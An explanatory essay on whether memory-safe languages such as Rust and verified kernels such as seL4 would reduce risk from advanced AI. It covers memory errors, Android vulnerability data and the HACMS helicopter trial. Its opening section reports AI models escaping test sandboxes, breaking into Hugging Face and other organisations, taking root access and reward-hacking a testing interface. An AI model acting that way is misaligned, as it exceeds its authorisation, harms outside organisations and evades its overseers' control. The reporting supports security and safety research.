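# Would better programming languages and operating systems reduce the risk from advanced AI, and when should they be a priority?

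## What software risk does advanced AI create?

Computer security is the practice of making sure that a computer does only what its owner allows. Much of it concerns mistakes in software. People write a huge number of programs, every large program contains errors, and some errors let an outsider take over the machine. Finding and exploiting such an error used to require a skilled person with time to spare. AI systems can now do much of that work, and in 2026 several of them broke into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

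Engineers have long had two partial remedies for faulty software. Some programming languages (the notations in which people write software) make whole kinds of error impossible. Some operating systems (the software that runs a computer and shares its resources among programs) confine the damage from the errors that remain. How much either would reduce the danger from advanced AI depends on how much of that danger arises through software errors.

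### A web server and its flaws

A computer that hosts a shop's website runs a program called a web server. A program is a list of instructions for the processor, and the web server's instructions are to wait for requests from the internet, find the right page and send it back. To read the disk, the web server has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and separates programs from one another. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2025) explains that the processor enforces this by running the kernel in a privileged mode, with access to everything, and all other programs in an unprivileged mode, where they can reach the hardware only as the kernel permits.

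A privilege is permission to do something on the machine, such as read a certain file or install a program. On Linux, the account with nearly all privileges is called "root". A sensible owner does not run a web server as root. Apache, a common web server, has a setting that runs it under a limited account, and Red Hat's *10.5.16. User* explains that visitors to the site cannot read any file that this account cannot read. An intruder who takes over the web server therefore gets the web server's privileges, and needs a further step to take over the whole machine, such as exploiting a flaw in the kernel. Heiser points out that nothing can stop attackers once they can run their own code in privileged mode.

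A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do something its owner did not allow. NGINX, which runs about a third of the world's web servers, had one for 18 years. Depthfirst, a firm that analyses code, found it in 2026 by running an AI scanner over NGINX's source code. iTnews' *F5 patches 18-year-old AI-found 'Rift' vulnerability in NGINX web server* describes the flaw as a buffer overflow, in which NGINX, under certain common settings, could write past the end of the memory it had reserved. The flaw scored 9.2 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

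An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and the NGINX case shows that a known vulnerability can still be hard to exploit. Depthfirst published a demonstration, but with a standard defence switched off. That defence places a program's data at random addresses so that an attacker cannot guess where anything is. AlmaLinux, which distributes a version of Linux, judged that turning the demonstration into a full takeover would take substantial work. With the defence on, an attacker can reliably cause only a crash, though that would still harm the shop. F5, the company behind NGINX, then issued a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, but it protects only the machines whose owners install it.

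Patching fixes flaws one at a time, and there are a great many. The Linux kernel has around 20 million lines of code and, Heiser estimates, tens of thousands of bugs. Most will never help an attacker, but Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) stress in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* that a single error, perhaps one line among millions, can be enough to give an attacker total control of a system.

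Instead of hunting for errors, programmers can show that a program has none of a given kind. They first need a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. A web server's specification might start with "The server sends only files from the public folder." A programmer can test a thousand requests and still miss one that breaks this rule, but a formal proof covers every possible request. A formal proof is a mathematical argument, which a computer checks step by step, that the program meets its specification under stated assumptions.

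Heiser's group finished such a proof in 2009 for seL4, a kernel of roughly ten thousand lines. The proof ran to 200,000 lines. Heiser calls the result "bug free" with respect to its specification, but a proof gives no protection against whatever the specification leaves out. The research paper on the proof, *seL4*, also assumes that the hardware, the start-up code, a few hundred lines of low-level code, and the compiler (the program that translates source code into processor instructions) all work correctly.

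### Four routes from software flaws to harm

Software flaws are a risk even without AI, but advanced AI, meaning systems that can carry out long and skilled tasks with little supervision, changes who can exploit them and what they can access through them. People can use AI to attack other systems, and an AI system acting on its own can break into systems to gain access or resources. Thieves can steal a model from its developer. Ordinary bugs can also corrupt the software that trains or runs a model.

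Attacks by people using AI tools are the most familiar of these risks and are already common. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026), the press release for the year's main international scientific review, says that criminals are using general-purpose AI and that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to people who lack the skill to attack unaided. Defenders have the same tools, as Depthfirst's find shows, but Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. Restrictions by AI companies offer limited help, because a capable attacker can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained numbers) and remove its refusals. If attackers will have the tools regardless, reducing the software flaws they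 exploit is a natural response. But AI also helps attackers write convincing fraudulent emails, which can trick people into revealing passwords without exploiting any software flaw.

Until recently, break-ins initiated by AI systems were mostly hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI was using sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to test how well its models could exploit software. Some of the test problems were so hard that no OpenAI model had ever solved them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models looking for the answers, without human direction, used flaws in a shared internal service to reach the internet, then used previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging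 Face's production servers and took root control of at least one. The models also attacked machines on OpenAI's own network. A recently disclosed flaw gave them root control of a Linux machine underlying the test environment, and they moved from that machine to others.

Software flaws explain other incidents from the same months less well. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. The tests were supposed to have no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left one open, so the models did not need to break out. They then used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. Even a perfect kernel would not have closed that connection or strengthened those passwords. Anthropic (2026) later found a fourth incident, from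 January. In a separate case, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had deliberately given its agents open internet access. Some of them took what AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) calls sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Stealing a model means stealing its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. They are a tempting target because the files are small relative to what they cost to make. In an early interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nova DasSarma, then lead systems architect at Anthropic, described a file of a few gigabytes that cost millions to make. Rescorla now puts the initial training cost of a model at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The larger worry is what a thief could do with the weights. Holden Karnofsky, whose proposed plan for AI safety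 has information security as one of its four parts, argues in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) that whoever takes the weights has the AI system itself. The thief can run it without paying for the training, and can retrain it to remove whatever the developer did to make it safe. Karnofsky thinks even imperfect security is worth having, because if it delays a hostile state's theft by some months, the developer may have a better system by then.

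Exploiting software flaws is one way to steal a model's weights, but DasSarma thought befriending an employee worked better than any technical method. A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without breaking in, by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers.

Bugs in a model's own software can cause harm without an attacker. Several of the definitions collected in *vulnerability*, from the American standards agency NIST, cover weaknesses that someone may trigger by accident as well as exploit on purpose. Training adjusts a model's weights according to a score, or reward. If the code that computes the reward has a misplaced minus sign, training will push the model towards whatever its developer wanted least. OpenAI found a subtler fault when a model had the task of recreating a piece of software. The model used an unknown flaw in the testing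 interface to reach the original program, copied it and received a high reward. Training on such rewards strengthens the behaviour that earned them. OpenAI thinks that this may have helped to produce the conduct that later reached Hugging Face.

These routes overlap. A flaw in training software may have made a model more willing to break into systems, and someone trying to steal model weights would want the same kind of administrator access that the model then gained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction, which helps readers who want to know where harm begins. The grouping is less useful to engineers, because a criminal, a spy and a misbehaving model can all exploit the same kernel flaw, and one repair prevents all of them from using it.

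### A correct program with the wrong aims

A fifth problem is that a model can pursue a goal nobody wanted even when its program runs exactly as written. This is not a software flaw in the sense above.

Trained models are harder to predict than ordinary software because nobody writes the rules they follow. In ordinary software, Rescorla explains, programmers write the rules that produce the behaviour, and although they make mistakes, the result is largely predictable. The program that runs a model is mostly arithmetic that combines an input with the weights to produce an output. An engineer could in principle prove every step of that arithmetic correct and still be unable to predict what the model will do with a new input. Nor would the proof stop a model from obeying an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email, because the software would be working as designed.

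OpenAI recalls an example from about ten years ago in which an AI agent learning to play a boat-racing game collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. By the usual account, the game awarded points as its programmers intended, but the points were a poor measure of winning the race. By contrast, the model that copied the original program through a hole in its testing interface exploited software that didn't work as its developers intended, and repairing the interface would have stopped that particular cheat. A similar repair would not have helped in the boat race, where the mistake was in the choice of what to reward. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes much the same distinction, with separate headings for defining a system's purpose and for assessing whether the system works as specified.

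The Hugging Face incident involved both kinds of failure. The models' aims were a problem because they pursued a test answer by almost any means, and some of their written reasoning noted that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised. They succeeded because the software around them had holes. Without those holes, the same models might have stayed in their sandboxes. Better aims could also have been enough without better software. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the newest model stopped of its own accord once it worked out that its target was real, but it had already broken in by then, so the example is only modestly reassuring.

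### The two questions

To estimate how far better languages and operating systems would reduce the risk from advanced AI, one can multiply the share of the total risk that depends on software flaws by the fraction of that share that better engineering could remove. If, for illustration, 40 per cent of the risk depended on software flaws and better engineering could remove half of that, the total would fall by 20 per cent. Someone who thinks that nearly all the danger comes from models with the wrong aims, and that such models could do harm without breaking into anything, will put the share that depends on software flaws close to zero and expect even flawless software to achieve little. People disagree about how much risk would remain.

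Both of the numbers being multiplied are hard to estimate. The first excludes attacks that rely on weak passwords, careless settings or deceived employees, although news reports call these "hacking" too. The second must account for attackers changing their methods. A thief who can no longer get in through the kernel may bribe an administrator, so thefts will fall less than flaws do.

Secure software is worth having at any time, but work on it should be a priority only when it is a better use of people and money than the alternatives. An engineer who spends three years on a safer operating system can't spend them studying why models cheat on tests. DasSarma described engineering talent as a bottleneck for AI safety, meaning the input whose shortage limits progress most, and Karnofsky thought demand for security specialists far exceeded supply. New languages and kernels take years to spread,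 which favours starting early. But if AI is about to make secure software much cheaper to write, the same money will buy more of it later, which favours waiting, provided the attacks don't come first.

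## How does a safer programming language remove vulnerabilities, and how many?

A safer language mainly removes memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Watson and colleagues estimate that memory errors have accounted for around two thirds of the critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser for over two decades. Nearly all of that software uses C or C++, which leave the programmer to manage memory. Other languages guarantee memory safety, meaning that a program can only read and write memory it is allowed to use at that moment. Memory errors have become much rarer where programmers have switched to one of these languages for new code.

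### How a memory error hands over a program

A program's memory is a long row of numbered bytes. When a web server needs room for a visitor's name, it reserves a stretch of bytes, called a buffer, and stores the number of the first byte, its address, in a variable called a pointer. Suppose the buffer has 16 bytes and the visitor sends 40. A C program that copies the name without checking its length will fill the buffer and then overwrite the 24 bytes after it. Nothing in the language stops this, because a C pointer doesn't record where the buffer ends.

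Often the result is only a garbled value or a crash. But a program also keeps in memory the addresses that determine which instructions the processor runs next. When one function calls another, the program stores the address to return to, often close to the called function's own buffers. If the visitor's extra bytes overwrite that return address, the processor will jump to wherever the visitor chose as soon as the function finishes. A skilled attacker points it at fragments of the program's own code that, run in the right order, do something useful to the attacker, such as starting a new program. Rules in the source code, such as a check that the web server sends only files from the public folder, no longer apply because the processor never reaches them. The attacker can do whatever the web server's account is allowed to do.

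The other common error concerns memory that the program has already given back. Programs reserve memory, use it and release it so that something else can use it. If a pointer to the released bytes survives and the program follows it later, the program will read or change whatever now sits there. Programmers call this a use-after-free. An attacker who can fill the released space with chosen data may get the program to treat that data as a trusted address. Here is a harmless example in C:

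```c
char *name = malloc(16);   /* reserve 16 bytes */
strcpy(name, "Ada");       /* store a name there */
free(name);                /* release the bytes */
printf("%s\n", name);      /* read them anyway */
```

A C compiler will accept these lines, perhaps with a warning. The program may print "Ada" if nothing has reused the bytes yet, which is one reason tests miss such mistakes. The error is easy to see in four lines, but in a large program the release and the later use can be in different files written by different people, and the use may follow the release only when two events happen in an unusual order.

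### What Rust's compiler checks

Rust is a newer language that offers about as much control over the machine as C. Its compiler keeps track of which part of a program may use each piece of memory. The same steps in Rust look like this:

```rust
let name = String::from("Ada");  // reserve memory, store a name
drop(name);                      // release it
println!("{}", name);            // error: borrow of moved value
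```

The compiler rejects the last line, so nobody can run the faulty program. The line breaks Rust's ownership rules. Every value in Rust has exactly one owner, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner is finished with it. Passing a value to a function makes that function the owner. Here `drop` takes ownership of the string and releases it, so the compiler doesn't let any later line use `name`.

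Moving a value every time a function needs it would be clumsy, so Rust also has borrowing, which gives a function temporary access to a value it doesn't own. Any number of functions may borrow a value to read it, or one may borrow it to change it, but not both at once, and no borrow may outlast the value. The ban on reading and changing at the same time prevents errors such as one that can occur when a list runs out of room. To add an item, the program may have to copy the whole list to a larger space and release the old one. If another part of the program still holds a pointer to the first item, that pointer now leads to released memory. A C++ compiler accepts this mistake, but Rust's compiler rejects the addition if the borrowed item is still in use.

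Buffer lengths are harder for the compiler to check, because the amount a visitor will type isn't known in advance. Rust therefore checks lengths while the program runs, and a program that tries to put 40 bytes into a 16-byte buffer stops with an error instead of writing past the end. The visitor may still be able to crash the web server. In Rust, the worst outcome of the 18-year-old overflow in NGINX would have been a crash. Attackers could reliably cause only a crash in the real NGINX too, but that depended on randomized memory addresses staying secret, and Watson and colleagues note that attackers can leak or guess such secrets.

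### Other ways to prevent memory errors

Java, Python and C# have been memory-safe for decades. They come with a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and releases memory that the program can no longer reach. Programmers never release memory by hand, so they can't do it too early, and the language checks lengths at run time as Rust does. Garbage collection uses extra memory and pauses the program at moments the programmer doesn't choose, which makes these languages a poor fit for kernels and device drivers. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, a report on Google's phone operating system, calls Java and Kotlin complementary to the low-level languages and not interchangeable with them. The software that runs Java, Python or JavaScript programs is itself often written in C or C++, so it can still have memory bugs. Watson and colleagues single out the JavaScript interpreters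 in web browsers, which run code from any site a user visits, so a hostile page can attack the interpreter even though JavaScript itself is memory-safe.

Another approach keeps the C code and adds checks around it. Some checks are used only in testing, such as memory checkers that crash the program as soon as it makes a bad memory access. Others stay on in the finished product. A "stack canary" is a secret value stored beside the return address, which the program checks before returning to see whether an overflow has changed it. These defences are easy to adopt and worth having. But each covers only some kinds of attack or relies on a secret, and Watson and colleagues find that the rate of memory vulnerabilities stayed roughly constant for over twenty years despite them. The security team of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, is now extending run-time protections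 for its C++ code while also moving some of the browser's central security checks to Rust.

Stronger type systems can also prevent vulnerabilities that don't involve memory. A type is a label, such as "number" or "text", that the compiler attaches to a value, and programmers can define more specific ones. A shop's website might have one type for text from visitors and another for text that is safe to put on a page, with a single function that converts the first into the second by disabling anything a browser would run. If a programmer forgets the conversion, the compiler reports an error. Google (2024) credits this approach with great success against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker puts code on a page and other visitors' browsers run it. However, someone must first think of the rule and write it into the types.

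### Where the figure of 70 per cent comes from

The common claim that 70 per cent of vulnerabilities are memory errors comes mainly from Microsoft and Chromium. Microsoft (2019) examined the vulnerabilities in its own products that had received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, and found that about 70 per cent each year were memory errors. Miller (2020), a Microsoft engineer, charted the share for every year from 2006 to 2019. Chromium's *Memory safety* counted 912 bugs of high or critical severity that had affected the browser's main release since 2015. Around 70 per cent were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-frees.

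Both counts cover flaws that people found and fixed in large C and C++ codebases. They leave out flaws in, for example, a company's Python website, as well as break-ins with a stolen password. They also don't measure attacks, and Miller's slides show that most vulnerabilities in Microsoft products were never known to have been exploited. So eliminating memory errors would not reduce break-ins by 70 per cent.

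Memory errors seem to be worse than the average flaw. Google describes them as more severe, more often remotely reachable and more likely to be exploited in practice than other kinds. A lot of important software is also open to them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the FBI and the American cyber-defence agency CISA found that more than half of critical open-source projects use memory-unsafe languages.

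### What happened in Android, Linux and Windows

The best evidence that changing languages works comes from Android. Around 2019, its developers began writing new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code unchanged. Memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024. Vander Stoep reports that they fell below 20 per cent in 2025.

A share can fall merely because other flaws become more common, so the absolute numbers matter too. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory vulnerabilities in Android for 2019. Google counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year, a drop of 84 per cent from 2019. If the shares and the counts cover the same flaws, other kinds of vulnerability rose from about 70 to about 115, and the total of known vulnerabilities fell by about half, from roughly 290 to 150. Android's code base grew over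 the same period.

Vander Stoep also compares the languages by vulnerabilities per line of code. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million. A rate based on a single flaw is uncertain, but by the usual statistical margin the true rate for Rust could be as high as about one per million lines, which would still be some 900 times lower than in C and C++. A bigger problem is that the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it for flaws. The C and C++ figure may also be on the high side, since Google (2022) gave it for "many" components and named media software, which processes complicated files from strangers. Correcting for these problems would probably shrink the gap but not close it, because it is so large.

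Google was measuring its own product, and it says that improvements it was making at the same time to the protections around its C++ code may have helped. Even so, *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review from NIST and two universities, graded fifteen proposed defences against AI-driven discovery of vulnerabilities and rated the evidence strong only for memory-safe languages. It also reports that no source has tested any of the fifteen against an AI attacker.

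Switching to Rust did not slow Android's developers down. Vander Stoep found that, for changes of similar size, Rust code spent about 25 per cent less time in review than C++ code, and developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

The 2025 share may no longer describe Android well. The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026) reports that one November 2026 bulletin fixed 216 flaws, 23 of them critical. Google fixed about as many memory errors in all of 2019, but we can't tell from the bulletin's total how many of the 216 flaws were memory errors.

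Linux and Windows are at an earlier stage. Linux has accepted Rust since late 2022, and its maintainers agreed in December 2025 that the language was no longer an experiment, but almost all of the kernel is still in C. Android's first Linux kernel with Rust support, version 6.12, came with Google's first production driver in Rust, and Google is working with partners on a graphics driver. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) concluded that tools and guidance were failing to prevent memory errors. The company began to put Rust into the Windows kernel in 2023, but the kernel still has far more old code than new.

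### Why new code matters most

Nobody can afford to rewrite all existing C and C++ code. Watson and colleagues cite an industry estimate of about a trillion dollars per billion lines, and the world has several billion lines. Automated translation may lower that cost. Google argues that most old code can stay, because people find and fix its flaws over time, leaving fewer of them.

If flaws survive for λ years on average, and each has the same chance of discovery in every year, then the fraction left after t years is e^(−t/λ). Google's average for Android and Chromium is 2.5 years. At that rate, e^(−2) or about 14 per cent of flaws remain after five years, so new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software, the ratio is 3.4. Google then simulated a code base that doubles every six years and takes ten years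 to move its new code to safe languages. By the end, the code base contained more unsafe code than at the start, but memory vulnerabilities had dropped sharply because almost all of that code was old and little new unsafe code was being added.

The formula's weak point is the word "survive", because an average lifetime can only include flaws that somebody eventually found. If old code also holds many flaws that nobody had the means to find, the formula will make it look safer than it is. Researchers disagreed about this long before anyone used AI to look for flaws. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a study of the operating system OpenBSD in which reports of flaws in the original code declined over seven and a half years, and a study of two web servers in which the rate of discovery stayed roughly steady.

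In *Security Fix Dynamics*, Beale (2026) measured how often Linux code of each age needed fixing. The rates barely changed from 2018 to 2025. Then, for code more than six months old, they rose to about three times the normal level by the third quarter of 2026, after a correction for better record-keeping. The increase was largest for the oldest code. Before the correction, code five to ten years old needed fixes at four to six times its usual rate, compared with two and a half to three times for code one to four years old. Fixes to older code that mentioned a use-after-free rose from 78 a quarter to 607, and those that mentioned an overflow or an out-of-bounds access rose from 96 to 712. Beale considers the evidence that AI tools caused the rise strong but circumstantial. The rise wasn't limited to Linux. Lbath and colleagues also looked at Windows and open-source packages, and found that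 severe bugs at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

Memory errors are a good target for AI because software can confirm them automatically. A memory checker crashes the program when a bad memory access happens, so an AI system can try thousands of inputs and immediately detect when one triggers an error. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) lists memory flaws that Google's AI tools helped find in the SQLite database and the OpenSSL encryption library. It also lists CyberGym, a benchmark that scores AI agents by whether they can trigger such a crash.

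Beale concludes that the old rates measured how fast people were finding flaws and gave little indication of how many were left. This is persuasive, because code that nobody has touched for eight years can't have got worse, except where changes around it exposed an error that used to be harmless. But these finds are not necessarily all dangerous. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a bug's age is no guide to its severity, since a twenty-year-old error in code that no attacker can reach may matter less than a two-week-old one that anybody can reach from the internet.

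Old code also still yields fewer flaws than new code. In mid-2026, developers were writing about 7 further fixes a year for every thousand earlier Linux fixes that were five to eleven years old, compared with 31 for every thousand that were one to three years old. Google's advice to start with new code is therefore still sound. Its hope that old code will become safe with time looks weaker than it did in 2024, and owners of legacy code (software already in use without these protections) will have to search it for flaws, translate it into a safer language, or confine it.

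### What a safe language leaves behind

More than 80 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory errors. Many flaws of this kind are logic errors, where the program does what its source code describes but the source code is wrong. Suppose a shop's website checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the order on the screen belongs to that visitor. Anyone with an account can then read other people's orders by changing a number in the web address, and Rust's compiler will not detect the mistake.

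Injection flaws also remain unless programmers use types to prevent them. In an injection, a program pastes a visitor's text into a command for another program, such as a database, which then carries out part of the text as an instruction. No language can protect an owner who runs the web server as root, or whose administrator chooses a weak password or gives the password away.

Some memory errors remain possible in Rust. An operating system sometimes has to do things that the compiler can't check, such as writing directly to a hardware device or calling a C library. Programmers put this code in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust allows a few extra operations and the programmer is responsible for using them correctly. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. The one potential vulnerability that Google found was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a library that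 decodes images. Google fixed it before release. Attackers could not have used it on phones with Android's standard memory allocator, which surrounds large buffers with inaccessible memory so that an overflow crashes the program. Vander Stoep's data suggest that a line of unsafe Rust is less likely to contain a bug than a line of C, perhaps because most of Rust's checks still apply and reviewers look at unsafe code more closely.

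A Rust program's security also depends on other software. A faulty compiler can turn correct source code into incorrect instructions, and Rust's compiler relies on LLVM, a large C++ codebase. A Rust program that calls a C library is exposed to that library's memory errors. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Rust greatly reduces the part that needs the most careful human checking, but a good deal remains.

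### Does the language matter if a program has a full proof?

Some programmers think that safe languages distract from formal verification, the kind of proof that Heiser's group produced for seL4. Proving a C program correct requires showing that every use of a pointer is valid, so a complete proof also rules out memory errors. Most of these pointer proofs are routine, and good tools could do them automatically. The hard part is proving that the program does its job, which takes about the same effort in any language. The seL4 kernel supports this view, since its developers wrote it in C.

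The argument is right, or nearly right, for a fully proved program, but hardly any programs are fully proved. The proof of seL4 was about twenty times as long as the kernel's code, and the Linux kernel is thousands of times larger than seL4. Rust's compiler checks ownership and borrowing at every build, and the programmer doesn't have to write a proof. Lbath and colleagues also note that most failures of verified systems have occurred at their interfaces with unverified code, and a safe language can protect much of that unverified code.

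## How does a secure operating system limit an attacker, and what has been shown in practice?

No programming language prevents every flaw, so designers of secure operating systems assume that an attacker will eventually control one of the programs. They try to confine the attacker to that program. Their best-known success came in 2017 on a self-flying military helicopter, where attackers who already controlled part of the main computer could not reach the rest of it.

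### How much code has to be right

An intruder who has taken over a shop's web server and wants control of the rest of the machine will probably look for a flaw in the kernel. Linux has a monolithic kernel, which means that its file systems, network code and drivers (the software that operates particular devices) all run together in privileged mode. A mistake in any of them, even the driver for one graphics card, can give the intruder control of the whole machine. Each machine loads only part of Linux's 20 million lines of code, but every line it loads belongs to the trusted computing base of every program it runs.

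A microkernel keeps in privileged mode only what can't work anywhere else. The seL4 microkernel, which is about 2,000 times smaller than the Linux kernel, schedules programs, controls which memory each can use, and passes messages between them. File systems and drivers run as ordinary programs with their own memory. An attacker who takes over the network driver can garble or drop traffic, but can't read another program's memory.

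That ratio overstates the difference for most uses. The web server still relies on a file system and a network driver, whichever mode they run in, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by seL4's developers, acknowledges that real systems have to trust much more than the kernel. The benefit is that each program depends only on the services it uses. The drawbacks are that requests one kernel used to handle now travel as messages between programs, and that developers have to redesign the software to fit.

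### A key to one file

Giving each program separate memory achieves little if the kernel grants every request a program makes. On Linux, a program normally has all the rights of the user who started it. An image viewer needs to read only the picture being opened, but it can read every file the user owns, including saved passwords. If a downloaded picture exploits a flaw in the viewer, whoever made the picture can read those files too.

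An object capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it. (This sense of "capability" is unrelated to the capabilities of an AI system.) On a system built around such tokens, when the user picks a picture in a file menu, the menu program gives the picture viewer a token for reading that one file. The viewer has no token for anything else on the disk. It can't forge one, because the kernel keeps the tokens in its own memory and the viewer refers to them only by position, as in "read using token 3". If position 4 is empty, a request to use token 4 fails.

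All access in seL4 works this way. One program can't stop another, or even send it a message, without a capability that permits that action. Since seL4 doesn't provide files, a file token would in practice be permission to send requests about that file to a separate file-system program.

Capabilities make it practical to divide a large program into compartments. Suppose the shop splits its website into a part that reads requests from visitors, a part that looks up orders and a part that charges cards. Attackers are most likely to take over the request reader, since it handles text from strangers, so its only capabilities are for sending messages to the other two parts. An attacker who controls it can't read the stored card numbers or install software. But the attacker can still send false orders, because sending orders is the request reader's job, so the other parts have to check what they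 receive. To do more, the attacker needs a second flaw, either in one of those parts or in the kernel.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

A flaw in the kernel would defeat every compartment at once, so Heiser's group put a lot of effort into proving seL4 correct. Their 2009 proof showed that the code matches its specification (functional correctness), but did not show that the specification describes a secure kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists later proofs that address this by covering integrity, confidentiality and availability. Integrity means a program can't change data without authorisation, confidentiality means it can't learn another program's data without authorisation, and availability means it can't interfere with other programs' access to resources.

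In the shop, the integrity proof would guarantee that a hijacked request reader can alter little beyond its own memory and the messages it sends to the other parts. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* also describes a result called authority confinement. Programs can pass capabilities to one another, but the proof shows that no program, including the request reader, will ever gain more authority than the system's access policy predicts. An engineer therefore has to check the policy only once. For some processors, a further proof covers the compiler's output, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

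Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 8,700 lines of C in the kernel, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages. Designing, writing and proving the kernel took about 25 person-years, or one person-year for every 300 verified lines. That total includes much new research and tool-building, and the work was done before AI could help write proofs. At the same rate, Linux would take roughly 67,000 person-years.

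According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the seL4 kernel's verified code since 2009. The developers are reporting on their own work, but they also report defects in the parts they had not verified, including the multicore version, the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. The comparison is fair because the same people wrote the verified and unverified code with much the same care. The defects in the multicore version matter to buyers because nearly every modern server has several cores.

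### What an owner still has to get right

The security proofs hold only if somebody sets the system up properly. If an engineer mistakenly gives the request reader write access to the card program's memory, seL4 will allow the writes. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* puts the number of objects and capabilities in a realistic system in the tens of thousands, far too many to arrange by hand. The developers therefore built a tool, CAmkES. An engineer describes the components and the connections between them, and CAmkES generates the matching capabilities and a proof that they match. There was also a proof for the program that hands out the capabilities at start-up, but it covered only a precise model of the program, not yet its actual code.

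Devices are a harder problem because disks and network cards often write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty or malicious one could overwrite the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that such devices must be absent or well behaved, and that their drivers therefore need verification too. Many computers contain a unit that restricts which memory each device can reach, which helps if the owner configures it correctly.

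### The helicopter trial

The strongest practical test of these ideas was the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran on several vehicles. One was the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a red team, professionals DARPA had hired to attack the helicopter, gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere.

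The helicopter had one computer for flying and another, the mission computer, for talking to the ground and running the camera. The mission software was originally a single large program on Linux. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* sets out how Boeing's engineers, most of whom were not specialists in proof, rebuilt it:

1. They moved the whole Linux system into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it made the next steps possible.
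2. They split the software into separate virtual machines with narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the ground link, the encryption and the mission manager as small programs in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors.
4. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux, expecting it to have vulnerabilities, and relied on seL4 to confine it.

The network component stayed in C. An attacker who controlled it could have injected or altered data packets, but could not have forged a command because of the encryption.

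For the later tests, the red team had all the source code and documentation and could see all external communications. It also had root control of the virtual machine that ran the camera, as if a first break-in had already succeeded. A magazine article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation says the team had six weeks with the aircraft.

The final test took place in flight over Arizona in February 2017, with two test pilots aboard. Rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance both attacked the mission computer. These were sensible places to start because, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), the helicopter stored its flight data through a USB port and the camera could help to steer. When the camera locked on to a point on the ground, the helicopter would circle it. The attackers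 therefore controlled software with a legitimate channel to the mission manager. The mission manager checked the camera's data before using it, and although the attacks compromised some subsystems, the helicopter completed its course without the safety pilot touching the controls.

The attackers' failure is impressive because they began inside the machine, with more information than real attackers usually have. But one team's failure doesn't prove that there was no way through, and the team worked in 2017, without today's AI tools. The designers also excluded radio jamming and assumed that nobody could break the encryption. Fisher, the programme's founding manager, writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that researchers proved several properties of the whole system, such as protection against unauthenticated messages. The developers are more cautious in their own account, where they write that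 the connection between the kernel-level proofs and the security analysis of the whole system remained informal.

The helicopter also suited the method unusually well. Its most important requirement was that only authenticated commands reach the flight computer, and engineers can enforce that by controlling which components can communicate with each other. A shop's order system is harder to protect because the program that attackers most want to control needs access to every customer's orders. If that program is large and full of flaws, even a perfect kernel will not protect the orders.

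Use of seL4 in aircraft has continued, but slowly. Eight years after the flight, Collins Aerospace (2025), the successor to one of the HACMS contractors, reported an initial integration of seL4 into its mission software.

### Bounds checks in the processor

Rebuilding a system around a microkernel takes a lot of redesign. CHERI, a processor design from Cambridge University and its partners, requires less work from programmers because the processor checks every use of a pointer.

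*PoisonCap* (2026) describes a CHERI pointer as carrying an address, bounds (the range of memory it covers), permissions such as reading or writing, and a tag that marks it as valid. The processor checks these before each access. If a C program copies a 40-byte name into a 16-byte buffer, the processor stops it at the seventeenth byte. An attacker who overwrites a pointer with a chosen address cannot use it to access memory, because ordinary data has no valid tag. Software can narrow a pointer's bounds but cannot widen them.

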